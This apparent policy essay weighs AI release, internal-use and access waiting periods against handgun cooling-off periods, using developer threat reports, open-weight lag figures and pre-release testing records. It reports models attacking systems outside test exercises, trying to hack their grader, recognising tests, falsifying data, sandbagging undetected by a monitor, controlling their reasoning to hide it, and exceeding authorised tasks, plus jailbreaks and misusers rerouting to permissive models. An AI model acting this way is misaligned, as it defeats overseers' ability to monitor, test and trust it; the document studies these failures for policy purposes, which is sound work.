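| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its own use of the model for capabilities research | End of training | 14 days | Anthropic | No |
| Amodei's legal wait | Use of the model to improve future frontier models | End of training | 60–90 days at first | An agency could extend it | Only if it becomes law |
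| Wang's proposal | Internal use, except safety testing | Filing of the hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Auditor can end it in an emergency | Only if it becomes law |
| Brinton's proposal | Use for internal research | End of training | Until public release | Developer, by releasing the model | Only if it becomes law |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release | Decision to pause | Until misuse filters improve | Anthropic | No |
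| Warner's bill | Release | Handover of weights to the NSA | At least 21 days | – | Only if it becomes law |
| 45-day Senate bill | Release | Start of federal access | 45 days | – | No; blocked in September 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Release of models judged unsafe | Government decision | – | Government or a federal court | Only if it becomes law |
| EU code of practice | Nothing directly; it advises on testing time | Start of testing | At least 20 business days for most risks | Developer | No |
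| Cyber access programmes | One user's access | Application | As long as the review takes | Developer | Company rule only |

### Ending on a date or on a condition

Some of these delays end after a set time, while others last until someone decides that a condition has been met. Anthropic has one of each, a 14-day wait and a pause on general release that lasts until its filters are good enough.

A date is easier to check, because an auditor who knows when training ended or when the developer filed the hash has little left to dispute. But the wait can end before anyone has fixed a problem that testers have found. If testers found on the ninth day of a ten-day wait that a model tries to evade its monitoring, the waiting rule alone would still let staff use the model two days later, so some other rule would have to stop them.

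A condition handles that case better because the delay lasts until the problem is fixed, which also gives the developer a reason to fix it quickly. CyberScoop reports that Amodei would rather block models that lack matching safeguards than limit computing power for AI research, partly because of this incentive.

The difficulty is that someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks disputes over these judgements are unavoidable because so little is known about measuring AI risk, but he would still rather have the government make the judgements than the companies. A company that sets its own condition can also lower the standard if a competitor gets ahead.

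Lifland and romeo describe a similar choice for internal research, between a lag and a freeze. Under a lag, researchers can use only models that have reached a certain age, or only models no more capable than those that existed a certain number of months earlier. Under a freeze, they can't use any model above a chosen level of capability. The permitted models keep improving under a lag, some months behind the newest ones, but a freeze stops that improvement until someone changes the limit.

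Waiting periods also differ in what happens if nobody reaches a decision. Under the Brady Act, the dealer could hand over the gun if the police hadn't answered in time. Under Anthropic's pause, by contrast, the models stay off general release until the company decides that its filters are ready. Under the Senate negotiators' draft, the government would have to act to stop a release, so a slow or understaffed agency would in effect let models through.

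A law could set a minimum wait and also require approval at the end of it. Amodei's principles would come close to this if Congress adopted them together. A developer would have to wait at least 60 days before using a model to help build its successor, and the government could still block the model's release or internal use after that if the model posed an unacceptable risk.

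## Would anyone cool off while an AI model is held back?

Probably very few people would cool off while a model is held back. A release delay starts when a developer finishes a model, so it has usually ended before a future misuser has any harmful plan to give up. An internal-use delay holds up researchers, who will want to build the next model just as much when the delay ends. Only an access wait resembles a handgun waiting period, because it starts when one person asks for a dangerous capability. But most of the misusers whom developers have described in detail worked for weeks or months, and many could have switched to another model.

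### The handgun argument in five premises

To carry the cooling-off argument over from handguns to AI, one needs five premises:

1. The harm comes from short-lived intentions.
2. The wait falls on the person who has the intention.
3. That person has no close substitute at hand.
4. Few people already hold the means.
5. The wait outlasts the intention.

These premises are only partly true even for handguns, since most people who die by gun suicide already had the gun. The table shows how well the premises hold for each kind of delay.

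| Premise | Handgun wait | Release delay | Internal-use delay | Access wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived intention | Often, for suicide | Rarely, in known cases | No, building better models is the company's business | Rarely, in known cases |
| Wait falls on the person who has it | Yes | Only if the plan forms before release | Yes | Yes, unless he uses someone else's account |
| No close substitute | Partly | Depends on what rivals have released | No, the previous model is nearly as good | Only for the newest capabilities |
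| Few already hold the means | No | Yes | No, the developer has the model | Yes at first, fewer as approvals build up |
| Wait outlasts the intention | Sometimes | Often, if the plan forms early in the wait | No | Rarely, in known cases |

### Plans that form after release

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and releases it on 30 May, after a 90-day delay. On 10 June a man loses his job, decides that night to break into his former employer's computers, and immediately opens an account and starts work. The release delay ended eleven days before he had any reason to want revenge, so it did not make him wait. If each new user had to wait seven days after requesting access, he could not have started until 17 June, by which time he might have calmed down.

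The equivalent rule for guns would keep each new pistol design off sale for 90 days, then let every buyer take one home immediately. It would not delay a purchase by someone who walked into a shop in a crisis the following year.

A release delay can still prevent some impulsive harm. If a man forms a plan in April that only the new model could help with, and his anger passes within a week, he won't carry it out. Suppose that ten people a month form such plans and that the plans last six days on average, which is roughly what the handgun evidence suggested for suicidal buyers. About 30 people would form a plan during the 90-day delay, and about 28 of them would have given it up by the time the model came out on 30 May.

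After 30 May the release delay stops nobody. A seven-day access wait would outlast about 69% of these plans, so it would stop about seven people a month, or 83 a year, for as long as the developer kept it in force. About four months after release, it would have stopped more people in total than the release delay. These numbers are invented, and they assume that people who misuse AI change their minds as readily as suicidal gun buyers do. Even so, a release delay prevents impulsive harm once for each new capability, while an access wait can go on preventing it.

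An access wait has a similar gap. If a developer approves a security professional in March and he turns against his employer a year later, he already has the capability, much like a gun owner whose crisis comes long after the purchase. The developer could at least withdraw his access if it noticed. It could also make users wait again for each new project, but that would burden honest users much more.

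A delay on internal use does affect the people whose work it is meant to slow, but they aren't acting on an impulse that could pass while they wait. Anthropic's researchers want to use a new model to build a better one because that is their job, and they will still want to after two weeks.

AI can also cause harm that nobody intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could do far more damage. For accidents like this during capabilities research,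 a delay can help only if someone uses the time to find the fault.

### Who misuses AI models, and for how long

The best evidence on misusers comes from the threat reports AI developers publish about accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state hackers, criminals seeking money, spyware sellers, state propaganda bodies and individuals with political motives. The table gives six cases from the report.

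| Who | Activity | How long |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause), working alone | Broke into websites and data systems used in European politics and media | A month |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Stole company data and demanded payment | About three weeks on one victim's stolen AI access |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies | About four days, after earlier attacks on hotel-booking and financial firms |
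| A freelance team in Russia | Wrote software for a swarm of attack drones | From mid-May 2026, on accounts opened months earlier |
| One operator in Bangladesh | Mass-produced false political news | Videos scheduled at least a month ahead, through 29 accounts |
| A researcher in a region where Anthropic offers no service | Planned bird flu experiments that could make the virus more dangerous | Several weeks and thousands of messages |

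All six cases look planned. The hacktivist comes closest to a lone offender acting on strong feeling, but built a tool to find exposed API keys (the codes that let a program use an AI model) and then spread the work across the stolen keys to avoid notice. The researcher seems to have been following an ordinary scientific career, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm.

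The data thieves had a lasting intention to steal, even though they chose their victims quickly. They look the most impulsive because they attacked whatever target was open and once went from first access to bulk theft within hours. But one of them had already downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords.

How quickly someone uses a model is therefore a poor guide to how long they have had the plan. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user had the model draft a complete grant application for pox virus research in about an hour. The research itself would have taken far longer, so a week's wait would hardly have mattered.

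OpenAI's reports describe much the same kinds of people. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including an apparent job scam run from Cambodia, deceptive employment schemes and covert political influence. The October 2025 edition describes an organised crime network, also apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing scams more efficient. The cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are again mainly scams and influence operations.

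More recent cases fit the pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports on criminals in the Cambodian town of Poipet who ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Russian and Iranian operations that used false-front journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. A romance scammer may spend weeks gaining a victim's trust, so waiting a few days for a better model would hardly hinder him.

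If plans like these last 30 days on average, only about a fifth of them would end during a seven-day wait for access. A state intelligence service has aims that last for years, so almost none of its plans would end in that time.

These cases are not a fair sample of misuse. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel ones and says that they "aren't typical misuse". It has also analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that set leaves out anyone its automated safeguards and investigators missed.

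Developers are probably more likely to detect planners than impulsive users. A gang that comes back every day for a month leaves a much longer trail than a man who gets help with one act of revenge and closes the app. Developers can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. The interviews with survivors of suicide attempts had a similar weakness, because they missed most of the people who had used guns. The threat reports are good evidence that many serious misusers are persistent, but they can't show that impulsive ones are rare.

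Impulsive misuse is probably most common where the harm takes little skill, such as faking a picture of a former partner or sending a stream of threats. A waiting period for access to advanced hacking or biology capabilities would not prevent these, because they don't require such capabilities. Harm that requires advanced capabilities has usually taken so long to prepare that a passing impulse would have faded first.

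Attacks may be getting faster and easier to carry out. Anthropic found that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one ShinyHunters attack, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A gun is so dangerous in a crisis partly because it takes so little time and effort to use. If an AI agent can carry out a whole attack in an evening, someone with a short-lived wish for revenge could do much more damage than before, which would strengthen the cooling-off argument for access waits.

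### What people can use instead

A person who can't get a new model can often use an older one. The cyber cases in Anthropic's report all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. This is probably partly because the safeguards on Fable and Mythos kept misusers away and partly because the older models were good enough for them. To the extent that the older models were good enough, holding back the newest model would have prevented little of this harm.

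An older model can be a poor substitute for a newer one. Anthropic's filters blocked the bird flu researcher's work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. The company judges that these gave limited help, mostly with data analysis, planning and other clerical work.

People can also get around a wait by using a rival service. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. When Anthropic's filters began to block requests, the platform's developer set the platform up to send them to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that misusers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A wait at one company would only inconvenience these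 users unless its model can do something that no other model can.

Some misusers steal access instead of applying for it. The hacktivist used only stolen keys, and the ShinyHunters affiliates switched to running their attacks with their victims' keys when they found them. According to Anthropic, some groups now try to reach restricted models through outside evaluators, trusted-access programmes and the companies that build on the models. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

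A waiting period for access to an AI model affects only people who apply, just as a handgun waiting period misses the many criminals who don't buy from a dealer. These cases suggest that people serious about misusing a model would often try to get access another way.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent of a private gun sale, because anyone can download one without the developer's permission. The main question is how much less capable they are than models whose developers control access.

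*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a general index of capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

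To test hacking ability, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. One network takes 32 steps to break through completely, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well. Barry made a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives a general estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, some public and some private.

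| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

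Open-weight models therefore lag closed ones by about three or four months in general and around half a year in hacking. The lag may be longer than public tests show, perhaps because developers can train a model towards questions they have seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in AISI's tests, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

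By Barry's estimate, someone a developer turned away in mid-October could download a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models of March or April. It would cost little to run. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. An access wait can therefore delay only harm that requires abilities closed models have gained in the past half year or so.

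The lag also limits how long a release delay can help prevent misuse. Suppose an open-weight developer, working independently, would match the new model 93 days after it was completed on 1 March. That would be 2 June, three days after the 90-day delay ended. The original developer would have had only those three days to sell the model while still controlling who used it.

The real limit may be looser than this. Raschka counts from the day a closed model reached the public, and notes that developers may have had equally good private models earlier. Some developers also train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. They can't do that with a model nobody outside the company can use, so holding it back might delay their models too.

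Private sales and existing owners weaken handgun waits in the same way. Downloaded models are harder to control than guns in one respect, because anyone can copy them without limit. They are also easy to misuse. When one of them refused a hacking task, AISI's testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

However, unlike an old gun, an AI model from last spring is less capable than a new one, so people who already have it can't do everything the newest model allows. A wait for the newest models may therefore have some effect on the most advanced misuse, but almost none on scams and false news, for which older models are good enough.

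A waiting period for access might also deter some people from applying at all, as purchase delays seem to have deterred impulsive handgun buyers during the sales surge that Koenig and Schindler studied. Someone merely curious about an AI hacking tool might not apply if access took a week, and so would not have the tool if he later lost his temper. No one seems to have tested this, and the wait would work only if he did not download an open-weight model instead.

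### Could the developer be the one who cools off?

The cooling-off argument may fit the developer better than the user. A company may release a new model too soon because a rival is about to release one. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute, and in November called that race "very real". If the rush is a kind of impulse, a compulsory wait might give the company time to reconsider.

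Cooling off is most plausible when the pressure to release comes from a single event. Suppose a rival launches an impressive model on Monday, and a company's executives want to release their own by Friday. A two-week delay could outlast the panic and let the safety staff finish their tests.

Short testing periods are easier to document than the reasons for them. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 were apparently the longest on record for outside testers of recent models, so others probably had less time. These short periods are consistent with hurry, but they don't show that competition caused it, and a company's own staff may have tested for longer. Anthropic has currently paused general releases although its rivals have not stopped, which suggests that competition doesn't always prevent a company from holding models back. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its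 lead for its mission, though that is the company's own account.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would not help with a hurried release, because it doesn't delay releases. The 21-day period before release in Senator Warner's bill would fit the cooling-off argument better.

The main objection is that a suicidal crisis often passes by itself, but competitive pressure does not fade in two weeks. When the wait ends, the company still has a rival, which may be closer to its own launch. A company also knows about the wait in advance and can plan its launch for the day it ends, while a person who buys a gun in a crisis has not planned ahead.

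Critics of Anthropic's proposals also think the danger will last far longer than the waits. Häggström compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, because the US lead is much shorter than that.

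A wait could still reduce the harm from competition if it bound every company. Suppose the law made each developer wait 60 days before releasing a finished model. No developer could gain an advantage by cutting a 60-day test to five days, so executives would have less reason to hurry, even if they felt as much pressure as before. The wait would work by coordinating companies, even if nobody cooled off or changed their mind. However, companies might hurry the training instead, to start the 60 days sooner.

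Amodei also thinks that slowing down requires more than one company's restraint. He proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, with government help where such agreements would be legally difficult, followed by an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A US law alone would leave Chinese developers free to release during the wait. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so American companies would probably still feel some pressure under a 60-day rule, and more under a longer one.

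## What can developers and defenders do with the extra time?

Developers can use a delay to find and fix faults in a model, and defenders can use it to repair software the model could help criminals attack. Both reduce harm even if nobody changes their mind. A few weeks seem to be enough for useful testing and for some repairs to the model, but repairing the software takes much longer. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had found with its AI models and reported to open-source projects.

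Using a release delay to find and fix problems is like using a handgun waiting period to run a background check, rather than to let the buyer cool off. When police used the Brady wait to look for a felony conviction, the result didn't depend on whether the buyer calmed down. The check's benefit was hard to separate from the wait's in the Brady studies, but this is less of a problem with release delays because hardly anyone cools off during them.

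A dangerous buyer with a clean record passes a background check, and a dangerous model can likewise pass if the tests miss its faults.

### How long outside testers get

Outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks with a new model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that evaluators have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. Most of the examples below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, whose author compiled them with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The last comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in September.

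| Model | Release | Tester | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
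| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Developers often don't say how long outside tests lasted, so these cases may not be typical.

Short tests can still find serious problems. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, though no real systems were within reach. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, the model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

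AISI could not finish testing whether a monitor could keep track of Astra during long tasks, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI published its finding that Astra makes such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models do.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had even less time with Astra. In one of its tests, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model, partly because the testing period was so short. It had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken a long time to develop.

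With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix the ones that don't work. Charnock and colleagues argue that this would reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers.

A longer wait would not remove some limits on outside testing. Outside testers often cannot examine a model's internal workings and can only send it requests and read its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most testers have also had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge a company's own safeguards.

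Testers may also be evaluating the wrong version. After its pre-release tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint that did better and was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A developer that kept improving a model during a 90-day wait could leave testers with out-of-date results.

A waiting period does not oblige a developer to give outside testers access. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had tested the previous version, which took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI recorded in 122 runs.

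### When a model recognises a test

Models now often recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Apollo read the reasoning that Astra wrote out before acting and found signs of this recognition in 41% of samples at one setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51%.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of all tests. Testers will measure a rate of about 0.5%. Running the same tests for another month will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be about half the true rate.

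A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and to avoid detection. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such underperformance. Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show whether it would hide its abilities without being told to.

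More time could help if testers used it to build more realistic tests. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 real coding tasks from inside the company, with another model simulating the computer's responses. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these, far less often than in Apollo's tests, though the two sets of tasks are too different for a close comparison. Astra produced about half as many seriously misaligned actions as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap remained when OpenAI excluded every case where either model mentioned a test.

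### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

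This is the clearest public case of testing that changed a release decision. OpenAI gave up a product it had described as state of the art in several fields, though no law required it to. A fixed wait without tests would only have delayed the same model's release.

The case also shows how much depends on the company. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result, like a gun dealer who runs his own background checks. If it had decided to release the model anyway, outsiders might never have learned how close the decision was.

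### Repairs to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model, and that it would expand its safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations 27 days after the announcement (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so the length of the delay is unclear.

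OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. It used the pause to isolate its networks, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back one large training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. For Astra, it also introduced safety tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by an initial period of restricted use. This is a kind of internal-use delay, though OpenAI does not say how long it lasts.

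The table compares Astra with its predecessor. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The decoys were systems OpenAI planted to see whether the model would break into them.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreak requests for hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into decoy systems | 56% | 0% |
| Refuses biology requests that SecureBio thinks it should | 66.2% | 82.9% |
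| Allows harmless biology requests | 99% | 95.3% |
| Follows instructions about what its written reasoning may contain | 48% | 93% |

The first three rows show clear improvements. The fourth shows a drawback for ordinary biologists. The last, which AISI measured, shows a new problem, because a model that can control its written reasoning can hide more from a monitor. OpenAI had not explained this change when it released Astra, and argued that the model's better behaviour overall justified the release.

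These figures compare two different models, and OpenAI credits part of the improvement to long-running work that reached back to the first stage of training, so they don't measure what the delay achieved. Better evidence of the delay's effect is that OpenAI's testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company then added protections against them. Four outside firms also tried to get past the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

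The result of zero for decoy systems may also depend on the test used. In simulations, AISI tested for a similar fault in a different way and found it in 12% of runs. If a developer repairs a model until it passes one test, the same fault may still show up in another.

Anthropic's repairs were also incomplete. Ticong reports that in one of the company's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic cautions that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour.

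### Giving defenders the model first

A release delay does little for the people who protect software unless they can use the model, or at least see what it finds, before attackers can. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, whose partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 partners to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary because the industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

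Within a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Open-source software is harder to repair because the people who maintain it are often volunteers. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real and report it privately, the maintainers have to write a patch, and users have to install it. By convention, the finder waits to publish the details until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

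The table uses Anthropic's own counts. Both sets appear on *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, where Coopersmith (2026) quotes the first and Anthropic (2026) gives the second.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days since Glasswing began | 45 | 209 |
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
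| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws, or 61%, still had no known patch 164 days later. Anthropic was too hopeful in May, when it expected many more patches soon because most of the 90-day periods had only just begun.

The counts include minor flaws, maintainers sometimes reject a report, and Anthropic misses some patches released without a public notice. But maintainers were clearly short of time, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

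VulnCheck, which sells security data, counts 37,966 findings and only 217 marked as fixed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) gives the same number of fixes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer, so comparing the two numbers makes the repair rate look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public figures also leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products. Outsiders can't check those repairs, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

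Repairs seem to go faster when an organisation owns the code and pays people to fix it. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic now offers volunteers a free scanner that sends a proposed fix with each report (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). VulnCheck objects that maintainers must still work out which reports are right. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

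### Repair times and attack times

In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported by then, so the average presumably leaves out the slower repairs.

Finding flaws and turning them into attacks takes much less time. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a six-hour run with Mythos that confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project. In OpenAI's laboratory tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and built a working attack within 12 hours. An attack on a browser took 29 hours, plus 12 more to adapt it to the official version.

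There seems to be no current public average for the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in a real attack. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the argument that this time is shrinking because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, which also suggests the time is shrinking. But VulnCheck knows of real attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

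The next table compares these times with waits of 14, 45 and 90 days. It assumes that defenders have access from the first day of the wait and that the wait delays release, which neither Anthropic's 14-day wait nor Amodei's legal proposal does.

| Work | Time needed | 14 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests, at their recent length | 3 days to 3 weeks | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
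| Outside tests, at the length the EU code advises | 20 business days | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's extra work on Astra | 27 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patching one serious open-source flaw | 2 weeks on average | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Patching it and giving users 45 days to update | About 59 days | No | No | Yes |
| Patching most of the flaws reported by 22 May | More than 164 days | No | No | No |

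A 45-day release delay would therefore give outside testers more time than they have usually had. Even 90 days is only long enough to fix the software flaws that maintainers deal with promptly. The time is still useful if defenders start with the flaws that would do the most damage, because attackers can't use a flaw that every important user has already patched.

### What the delay costs other people

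Security workers outside the chosen group also have to wait. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate defensive work. When asked to build test attacks that show whether a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September, so a German hospital's security team could not have used it.

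Waiting periods may also harm patients by delaying new treatments. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because of its potential benefits to medicine. Suppose a new model would speed up the arrival of a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. If delaying the model by 90 days delayed the treatment by as long, about 2,500 more people would die. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model and much of the work takes place in laboratories and clinical trials. A developer could also give vetted medical researchers early access, as Anthropic did for security teams.

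Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. A rival may gain customers in the meantime. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release timelines while both were preparing to go public. Companies in China might also gain from a delay.

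Rivals also limit how long defenders have. OpenAI released Astra 149 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and released it with safeguards. If a rival had released a similar model without safeguards, the defenders' head start would have ended that day, whatever Anthropic did.

### Ending the wait when the work is done

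The case for ending a wait when a condition is met, rather than after a fixed period, is that nobody knows in advance how long the work will take. OpenAI restarted its large training run when the new requirements were in place, and it never released GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its standard. If Anthropic had promised to release Mythos Preview after 90 days, the wait would have ended on 6 July 2026 even if the work was unfinished.

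A badly chosen release condition may never be met, or may be too easy to meet. Suppose Anthropic had promised to hold the model back until maintainers had patched every flaw it reported. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled between May and November, so searching harder would have lengthened the wait. Anthropic instead made release conditional on stronger safeguards against misuse, which was more achievable. By September the public could use Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks the riskiest work. A condition can also be too easy to meet if the developer writes the test and the model detects that it is being tested.

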